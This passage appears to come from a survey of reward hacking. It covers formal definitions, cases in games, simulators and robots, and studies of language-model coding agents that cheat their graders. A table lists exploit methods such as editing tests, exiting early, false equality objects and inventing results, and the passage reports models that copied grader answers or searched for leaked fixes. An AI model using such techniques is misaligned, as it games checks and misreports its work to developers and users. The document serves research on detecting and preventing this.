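Simplifications are harder to find, even in small worlds. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states and two actions, which has four policies that never randomise. Only 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of those policies can come from a reward function. Any reward function that gives three of the policies the same return also gives it to the fourth.

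### Errors in a learned model of the world

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the ranking definition to errors in world models, which are learned approximations of how the environment responds to actions. Some agents plan or train inside a world model, and the model may be wrong even when the reward is right. The paper calls two transition models exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another under the first model but a lower return under the second.

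The flat-surface argument does not apply here because return is not linear in the transition probabilities. The paper instead compares the directions in which each return rises fastest as the agent adjusts its policy. If the directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree everywhere, the two models give the same ranking of all policies. So on any policy set that contains an open set, every pair of models is exploitable unless the two are equivalent or one is trivial. The same argument gives Theorem 1 on rewards as a special case.

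Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. If a faulty world model ranks two policies in the wrong order, there is a proxy reward that ranks them in the same wrong order in the real environment. But some cases of reward hacking have no counterpart in model exploitation. Suppose the true reward is given for one action and the proxy reward for another, regardless of the state. The proxy is hackable, but no error in the world model could produce the same mistake, because the agent's return does not depend on where its actions lead.

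For a finite set of policies, there may be no unexploitable world model that is not equivalent to the true one. The paper gives an example with three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order, so no such model exists. Using the wrong model does no harm in this example, because it ranks the policies in the same order as the true model.

The paper's positive result ignores small errors. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if they disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the models in the probability of any outcome of a single action. Such a disagreement is impossible as long as the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

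$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If the model becomes a hundred times more accurate, the horizon grows only to 101 steps.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it is symmetric. A pair of policies counts against a proxy even if the agent would never encounter the policy with low proxy return and high true return. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would earn little dishwashing reward and a great deal of true reward. But there is no reason to worry that training will reach that policy and then abandon it.

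A more realistic concern is that an agent may find a modest, useful policy early in training, so that the designer trusts the proxy, and then lose true return as the proxy return keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later definitions could ignore small differences in true return, or weight each pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it.

They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and leave it to experiments to show when hacking happens. A small experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) illustrates why the ease of finding an exploit matters. A simulated robot on a five-by-five grid could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a simple sensor treated both as clean. Hand-written programs for the two strategies had almost the same average sensor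 score, 23.9 for using the bin and 24.0 for hiding. But hiding dirt takes one action, while putting it in the bin takes a long sequence of actions. An agent trained on the sensor score alone reached 23 points without delivering any dirt to the bin. The experiment used a single layout, so it does not show how common such outcomes are.

Even with these reservations, Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is hackable on any rich set of policies. A reward for washing dishes, for example, is a proxy for everything people care about, including the state of the kitchen floor and the safety of the cat, and it is not equivalent to that broader reward. They say designers must therefore limit either the agent's policies or how hard it optimises, and should check a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

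### The base-policy definition

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that would not reject nearly every proxy. They required it to separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal and to give a threshold of true return below which behaviour counts as hacking, and they used a base policy to meet both requirements.

They argue that a designer who writes a reward by hand usually imagines some ordinary range of behaviour and picks a measure that tracks her goal within it. So they call $\tilde r$ a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In symbols, $\rho > 0$, where

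$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde r(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde r)}{\sigma_{\tilde r}}\cdot\frac{r^*(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, r^*)}{\sigma_{r^*}}\right]$$

Each fraction measures how far a reward is above or below its average under the base policy, in units of its standard deviation $\sigma$. Their product is positive when both rewards are above average or both are below. A learned reward also qualifies if its designers train it on the base policy's behaviour and it predicts well there.

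Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, r^*) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, r^*)$$

The proxy is hackable if this is true of some policy with the highest possible proxy return.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a road with many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total commuting time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, the self-driving cars follow a standard model of human driving, and higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When they trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average, while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

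The correlation fails here because human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so the base policy provides no evidence about what happens when cars do. Even a perfect correlation would not help. Suppose the base policy leads only to free-flowing traffic, with a speed of 60 and a true reward of 0, and congestion, with a speed of 20 and a true reward of −10. The correlation is then 1, but if a blocked ramp gives an average speed of 70 and a true reward of −100, maximising speed still leads to the blocked ramp. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in situations the base policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also use the correlation to prove that the harm is limited when the agent's occupancy measure stays close to that of the base policy.

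They tested the definition in five environments. In each, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy produced a much lower true return. The figures are medians over five training runs, and the units differ from row to row.

| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | True return of base policy | True return after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
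| Traffic control | Measures average speed, not commuting time | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of some measures | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the price of insulin ahead of health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language-model answers | Comes from a smaller, less reliable reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays extra for a spot where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

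The table shows that the definition covers cases that researchers already regarded as reward hacking. Three of the environments came from an earlier study of reward hacking, and the tomato world was designed to demonstrate it. The table is weaker evidence that the definition excludes cases that are not reward hacking. In the language-model row, the "true" reward was a larger learned model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that an agent could hack that reward too if it optimised hard enough.

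### Where the definitions disagree

The two definitions disagree about a proxy equal to minus the true reward. This proxy puts every pair of policies with different returns in the wrong order, so under the ranking definition it is as hackable as a proxy can be. Under the base-policy definition, its correlation with the true reward is −1, so it is not a correlated proxy and optimising it does not count as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is the right answer, because such a reward was never a reasonable stand-in for the goal. Optimising it would have terrible results, but this would be reward misspecification without reward hacking.

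The definitions also differ when optimising the proxy produces a mediocre policy that still improves on the base policy. Suppose the base policy has a true return of 50 and optimising the proxy produces a policy with a true return of 60. Another policy has a true return of 90 but a lower proxy return. The proxy is hackable under the ranking definition because it ranks the policy worth 60 above the one worth 90. Under the base-policy definition, no hacking has occurred, since 60 is higher than 50.

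A proxy that fails the base-policy test usually fails the ranking test too. The optimised policy has a lower true return than the base policy and, unless the base policy already maximised the proxy, a higher proxy return, so the true and proxy rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders. A proxy can still fail the ranking test but pass the base-policy test, as the mediocre policy shows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore calls the base-policy definition the less strict of the two.

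The base-policy definition depends on the choice of base policy, which the ranking definition does not require. If the designer in the example had used a base policy worth 70 instead of 50, the same trained agent would count as hacking its reward. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that a policy can fall below a good base policy and still be beneficial. They also note that a single threshold does not measure how badly a policy performs. In the traffic simulator, a true return of −2,281 would count as hacking just as −57,380 does. They object similarly to the ranking definition, because a designer who knows that two rewards are hackable still does not know whether the trained policy will help or harm her.

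Marklund and colleagues propose to measure harm between two reference points. The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the true return of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want. In the building game *Minecraft*, the baseline might be a city that a player keeps improving, and the orthogonal value that of a world filled with random blocks. For $\eta$ between 0 and 1, a true return $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

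$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

In Marklund and colleagues' worked example on a grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that brings the return down to 3.9 has undone half of what people had achieved. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. This scale measures the outcome and not its cause, so it complements a definition of reward hacking but cannot replace one. It is also hard to apply, because it requires a probability distribution over the designer's possible true rewards. The paper calculates both reference points only for the grid, and its argument about *Minecraft* is informal.

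## Unexpected high-return behaviour in games, simulators and robots

A hackable reward causes trouble only if an agent finds behaviour that exploits it. Researchers have described dozens of such cases, most of them in video games and physics simulators, where they can replay the agent's behaviour and compare it with its score. More recent experiments with robots compare a flawed reward with a correct one under the same training.

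### Rewards that refill

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play it, using the game's score as the reward. The score does not directly reward progress around the course, but OpenAI had assumed that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet scored more than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players.

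OpenAI did not report a fix, but it suggested several possible ones, including human demonstrations, a little human feedback, and a "common sense" reward learned from many similar games. It also warned that the last could fail. An agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might give it little weight in a setting where leaving the road is dangerous.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description fits the targets' purpose in the game, but a shaping reward is normally added to a reward for the goal itself. If the target points were the whole reward, making them potential-based would have stopped the circling but given every policy the same return.

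Potential-based shaping would have helped more in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. The Protoss, one of the game's armies, have shields that regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave weakened Protoss units alive, let their shields recover, and then shoot the shields down again. The designers later patched the exploit. If they had used the enemy's remaining health and shields as a negative potential, the agents would have lost about as much reward when a point regenerated as they gained by removing it again.

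Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game in which tens of thousands of actions can pass before a major achievement. To encourage exploration, he stored shrunken images of the screen and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen had no close match among them. The agent soon learned to go outdoors but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

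In all three games, agents got more reward by returning to a source that refilled than by making progress. Each scoring rule might have worked in a slightly different environment. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have gone in circles on a course without the lagoon or with the targets elsewhere. A designer therefore cannot judge a reward function without also examining the environment.

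### Human judges and learned rewards

People can usually see that a boat going in circles is not racing, so letting them judge the behaviour directly may seem safer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a practical way to do this. A neural network learns a reward from a person's choices between clips one or two seconds long, and the agent trains on that reward while the person continues to compare new clips.

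In one task, the agent had to grasp an object with a robotic claw, and judges preferred clips that looked like grasping. The judges saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object. This made it appear to be holding the object without the fine control that real grasping requires. OpenAI's blog post on the project, which Dharna and colleagues quote, reports that the team solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

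A learned reward can also fail even when the judgements behind it are sound. Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, resulting in extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. They attribute this to changes in the agent's occupancy measure as it learns. The early comparisons covered only the situations that an untrained agent reaches, so the reward network captured only part of the true reward.

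In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more systematically on nine games. In most of their experiments, a program replaced the human judge and preferred whichever clip had the higher game score, which let them check the learned reward against the true one. They took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than an agent trained alongside a reward model that was still learning, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the reward predicted by the model rose dramatically while the actual score collapsed.

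The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons. When an exploit became common in the agent's behaviour, the judge saw clips of it and ranked them lower, which corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during continuous feedback too, especially when the labels contained errors.

Failure in three out of nine games is a rare example of a failure rate, but the rate does not carry over to other tasks because Ibarz and colleagues chose those three games for being hard to explore.

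Human judges caused another problem by tending to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, apparently to encourage it. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent earned reward by repeating the same fruitless movements. More feedback of the same kind would not fix this, because the reward model had learned the judges' preferences correctly.

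### Bugs in games and simulators

In the hide-and-seek game where hiders had run away with a wall, the exploits continued after the researchers enclosed the playing area. As the researchers had hoped, the hiders learned to lock blocks into doorways, and the seekers learned to climb over walls using ramps. But the seekers later learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, jump on top of the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders also found that pushing a ramp into a corner at a certain angle sent it through the wall and out of the game. Dharna and colleagues record a fix for the unbounded playing area but none for these two bugs.

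The StarCraft agents that left the battlefield so that the game's built-in program would fight for them looked successful at first. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the experiments, recalls that the rewards were going up and the team thought the agents were learning to win. The team discovered what the agents were doing only when it looked at their behaviour. It had trained these agents without the damage bonus that led to the shield exploit, but that did not prevent this one.

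The *Minecraft* crafting glitch earned the agent rewards for items it had not made. It occurs when a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills. The researchers first trained their model to imitate videos of human play, then improved it with reinforcement learning, and the exploit appeared during reinforcement learning. It did not appear when they started from a model that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, when people reliably make crafting tables and simple tools. The researchers think this habit led the agent to craft real items, which earned more reward in the long run because real tools can be used to make better ones.

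An agent in NetHack exploited a faulty check for success. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in the dungeon. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of progress in the game to build an additional reward for exploration. Their agent was credited with success in 40 percent of attempts, far more than earlier methods, but they found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes every monster change its appearance at each step. Eventually a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function recorded a success. Earlier agents had trained on the same task without exploiting the check, but that was no evidence that the check was sound.

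An agent trained inside a learned simulator can exploit any error in the simulator. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the shooting game *Doom* and let an agent practise in the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs, and could even make a fireball vanish as it formed. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that such a policy would fail in the real game, where moving this way does not have these effects.

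Software tests have the same weakness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by changing them at random and keeping versions that pass more tests. Given a faulty sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, because the tests checked only that the output was in order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score. The researchers inspected the winning programs by hand and found them still broken. Language-model agents that write code now face the same type of test.

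### The evolved radio

Physical hardware gives an optimiser more to exploit than a simulator does, because a simulator contains only what somebody put into it. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The algorithm connected transistors through programmable switches on a real circuit board. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency, to see whether evolution would find another way to set it.

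A circuit earned points for producing any signal, more for a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and more again for keeping that frequency steady. Rewarding any signal gave the search somewhere to start. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers in the laboratory. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and over that time the signal was stable enough to count as steady.

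Revising the circuit diagram would not have helped anyone predict this, because the signal came from outside the circuit. A more practical approach to physical exploits is to limit the controls available to the system. When the fusion controller used the wrong magnetic coils, its developers removed those coils from its controls and retrained it. It then kept the plasma stable without straining the machine.

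### What collections of anecdotes can establish

Most of these accounts come from two collections. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms from 90 submissions, and a later collection by Dharna and colleagues has 26 from across machine learning. Sixteen of the 26 are new, mostly told by the scientists who ran the experiments, and the other ten come from public sources such as papers and interviews. Not all of the accounts describe reward hacking. For example, the second collection includes AlphaGo's Move 37.

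First-hand accounts are much better than stories passed between laboratories, but even careful retelling introduces errors. Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as one of the Atari games in a standard research collection, but OpenAI ran it in its own system, Universe. In some cases the people involved never learned exactly what had happened. One team trained a program to set tasks for two competing agents. The program made tasks that were easy for one agent and impossible for the other, and the researchers could only guess how it told the agents apart.

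A larger problem is that both collections were selected for surprising cases. The call for the second asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and the organisers also approached researchers they knew had one. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection. Neither collection counts the training runs in which nothing unusual happened, so readers can't use them to calculate how often a reward function leads to an exploit. Dharna and colleagues may be right to conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but they can't establish this from 26 selected stories.

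There is also a bias against reporting exploits. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix it and leave it out of the paper. The published literature may therefore contain far fewer exploits than laboratories have seen.

Some conclusions, though, require only that a few exploits exist, so selective reporting does not weaken them. One well-documented exploit proves that a certain type of reward can fail and shows how. Similar cases from different learning methods show that no single algorithm is responsible. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over ten seconds, and they grew tall and fell over instead of walking. Reinforcement learning later produced similar tricks in a two-dimensional simulator. An evolutionary method produced a way for a six-legged robot to travel upside down without its feet touching the ground,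 and a reinforcement-learning method produced the humanoid that slid on its hips.

### Harmless exploits and quick repairs

Nearly all of these exploits were harmless, and the researchers often fixed them within the same project. OpenAI called the circling boat "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game", and Sims only had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. These cases are good evidence that a researcher who can watch an agent, stop it and start again has little to fear from a simple exploit.

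However, fixing one exploit may only lead to another. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and at first he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Scores improved almost tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Another team used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it first put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists on the team corrected their energy model, but the algorithm found another physically impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

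The repairs also depended on someone noticing the exploit. Whidden's agent was visibly stuck, and Krcah's creatures had suspiciously good scores. The StarCraft team saw the reward rise, as it also does when training succeeds. Most exploits in the collections are plainly absurd once a person watches them, partly because an exploit that looks like good work is less likely to surprise anyone and so less likely to be retold as an anecdote.

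The lack of damage in these cases is also weak evidence that similar behaviour would be harmless in other settings. A boat fire in a game harms no one, but the same disregard for collisions would be dangerous in a real boat. The fusion controller is the clearest exception in the collections, because the physicists feared that its strategy would eventually break their reactor. Its behaviour was no more reckless than that of the game-playing agents, but it was connected to expensive equipment.

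Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts usually write detailed reward functions by ad hoc trial and error. A reward function in use has therefore often been corrected several times, and its designer has good reason to trust it in the situations she tried, but much less reason to trust it in others.

### Controlled experiments with simulated and physical robots

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by planting a flaw and watching what the agent does. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) did this in three simulated control tasks. In one, a robot could tamper with its reward by moving into a particular region, as if it were holding down a button. Random movement was very unlikely to reveal this, but TD3, a standard learning algorithm, consistently discovered the exploit when the robot's target happened to lie inside the region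 in one episode. Other flaws imitated sensor failures, such as false readings from a legged robot's motion sensor under strong impacts. The study cannot show how common such flaws are, because the experimenters planted them, but it does show that one lucky episode can be enough for an agent to discover an exploit. This may be why a flaw can go unnoticed through many earlier runs.

Other recent studies examine flaws that nobody planted. Robot developers increasingly use learned visual rewards, which are models that score a robot's performance from camera images and an instruction. Many of these models estimate how far the robot has progressed through a normal successful attempt. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that this estimate may stay high after a wrong move. They instead compare each movement with the change that a successful attempt would produce at that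 moment, and report that this reduces reward hacking.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues trained one group of policies on scores from Robometer, a visual reward model, and another on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Both groups had the same starting policy, training method and amount of training.

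Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed but pulled the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, further open. Training on the true record raised success by 13.9 percentage points and barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures. Training on Robometer, a reward model, raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs, and a second reward model gave similar results.

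Robometer scored successes higher than wrong-drawer failures only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The two checks a developer would normally make here would not reveal this problem. The robot's success rate went up, and a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. That figure was high because most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little, and these are easy to recognise.

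To explain the result, Luo and colleagues use a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Let $x$ be one attempt at the task, $r(x)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy then changes the probability of each attempt as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose that 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve little. If the first two outcomes score 0.6 and the third scores 0.2, with $\beta = 0.4$, training makes each of the first two about 2.7 times as likely relative to the third. The shares become 30%, 25% and 45%. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures become more common, even if successes score slightly higher.

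Luo and colleagues also used this reasoning to predict an exploit. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks could replace only correct ones, and would become more common only if Robometer scored them higher. The researchers examined three cube arrangements and predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of them. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

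They then ran the drawer policies on a physical robot arm without further training, with 120 attempts for each row of this table.

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the repaired Robometer score | 18.3% | 10.8% |

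Wrong-drawer failures differ by 14.2 points between the second and third rows, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The robot had learned the behaviour in simulation and carried it over to the real cabinet.

The repair in the last row needs no human labels. Luo and colleagues redrew each attempt with every object not mentioned in the instruction returned to its original position, then asked Robometer to score the new images. Robometer no longer scored pulling the upper drawer as progress, so training stopped encouraging it. They had designed both tasks so that the robot could confuse one object with another, so the results do not give a failure rate for robots in general. But the comparison with the true record shows that the reward caused the increase, and shows it more clearly than any anecdote in the collections can.

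## Unexpected high-return behaviour in language-model agents

Language-model agents that write software face the same type of test as GenProg, the program-repair system that passed its sorting tests by always returning an empty list. GenProg changed programs at random, whereas a language model can read the tests, run commands and reason about what a test checks, so it has more ways to pass without doing the work. The evidence is also better than it is for most game-playing agents, because researchers have counted exploits over thousands of attempts instead of collecting anecdotes. But the counts come from very different settings, which limits the conclusions they support.

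### How graders train language models

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model is the policy and the reward comes from a grader. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the grader is a learned reward model, a second language model or a checking program.

In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the model makes several attempts at the same task and the grader scores each one. Training then makes an attempt more or less probable according to its advantage,

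$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem it cannot solve. Seven are honest and score 0, while one tricks the tests and scores 1. The trick has an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest attempt about −0.4, so the trick is the only behaviour that training encourages. If all eight attempts had passed honestly, the scores would not differ and the model would learn nothing from the task. Hard problems therefore give an exploit its largest advantage over honest work.

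Developers build many programming tasks from the public history of real software, as Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). They take a past bug report, give the model the code as it stood before the repair, and run tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing these tests is a proxy for a correct repair, because a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs. The testing program also has to run the agent's code, which can interfere with the test. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, describe this weakness in pytest, a common testing tool that also loads configuration files from the agent's folder. In mathematics and science, where the grader usually checks only the final answer, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a derivation.

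These gaps allow several kinds of exploit:

| Exploit | What the agent does | Why it can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | Writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs | The tests try no other inputs |
| Editing the tests | Changes or deletes tests, or alters how the testing program reports failures | The grader trusts files that the agent can change |
| Exiting early | Ends the testing program with a success signal before it checks anything | The grader reads only the signal |
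| False equality | Returns an object that counts as equal to any expected answer | The comparison runs on the agent's own object |
| Recovering the solution | Finds the published repair or a stored answer and copies it | The grader does not check where the work came from |
| Inventing results | Writes plausible files without doing the steps that should produce them | The grader checks only that the files exist and have the right format |
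| Guessing and checking | Finds an answer by search or from memory, then confirms that it fits | The grader ignores the derivation |

Editing the tests and exiting early are reward tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because the agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. Special-casing leaves that process intact. Copying a published repair is harder to classify because the resulting program works. It may satisfy a user who only wants working software, but not a developer who is training or testing the model's ability to repair software, because the score no longer measures that ability.

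### Exploits on tasks with an honest solution

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Some models found leaked solutions in a task's files, and some copied answers from the grader. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, caution that METR's cases come from particular tasks and are not an estimate of how common the behaviour is.

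*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents used exploits on tasks that they could complete honestly. Thirteen models from four companies worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with a command line and Python. They processed data, searched logs for the cause of a fault, made programs faster and reconstructed damaged records. Each model received 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. The instructions did not mention exploits or monitoring. An automated classifier searched the record of each run for exploits. Thaman found three false alarms in a manual check of 50 flagged runs, and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs.

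In one task, the agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. Another task required training a small model and reporting its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission, found that the program never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented figures with an empty model file.

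The exploit rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.9% (95% interval 10.0–18.5%) for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest of the thirteen models. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training data, had a rate of 0.6% (0.1–2.6%). V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. The two models' intervals do not overlap, and R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks.

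This is good evidence that the later training made the difference, but it does not isolate reinforcement learning. V3 is a finished model, not an untrained base, and the two training processes differ in other ways, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gap in hacking, since V3 completed 77.8% of its tasks and R1-Zero 81.2%, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% without any exploits. Claude's developers also used reinforcement learning, as one part of a longer process aimed at safety and helpfulness. The results suggest that reinforcement learning can increase hacking and that other training can counteract it.

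Thaman then made the honest work harder without changing the available exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all thirteen models. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%. The two Claude models' rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, but the samples are too small to confirm the increase for either model alone. Exploits also became much more common when chains reached five tasks. In every family, the grader first checked work against hidden data at the fifth step, so the agent could no longer confirm its own work. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their rates may not apply to newer ones.

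### Searching for a published repair

Gui tested more recent models on 20 programming tasks from the Linux kernel, the FFmpeg video software and the LLVM compiler tools. Eight models from five Chinese developers made three attempts at each task, and Claude Opus 4.8 served as a separate baseline. The sandbox had no network access, and Gui had removed every later version of the code, so the agents could not find the published fixes.

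Many of the models looked for the repair anyway. They usually began with an honest attempt and started searching when they made no progress. Some looked for later versions in the project's records, including deleted data, and others searched the rest of the machine. At least one model searched on 18 of the 20 tasks, and the two exceptions were among the easiest. On a Linux task, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmark builders often copy an entire project and that the repair might still be in the copy. It searched repeatedly, found nothing, and returned to its own plan.

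Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost none of this behaviour. Its only flagged action was looking up installed software packages in a task about a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

None of the searches could succeed, so Gui's results show what the agents attempted, not how often they earned a reward by cheating. The categories are also broad enough to include listing the machine's installed libraries, which a programmer might do for legitimate reasons. Gui gives no overall rate. Gui believes the models learned to search in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, because training would have reinforced any search that worked, but Gui did not examine how developers trained these models.

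When a model can find an existing repair, copying it can inflate the model's score considerably. Gui cites an analysis by the programming-tool company Cursor, which found that one frontier model had retrieved the repair in most of its successful attempts. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the web and to the project's history.

### Right answers without a derivation

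In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in science and mathematics. They call a correct solution hacked if the model used a shortcut in place of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Such shortcuts include numerical search, generalising from a few cases, and recalling a plausible answer and checking only that it fits. The same technique can be legitimate elsewhere. For example, trying possible roots of an equation is fine if the method is accepted and the solution covers every possibility.

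An example from Ren and colleagues shows how difficult it can be to distinguish a hack from a legitimate solution. A problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model estimated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of using the intended number theory. But every number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right. The solution is a hack only if the problem's author wanted to test a different method.

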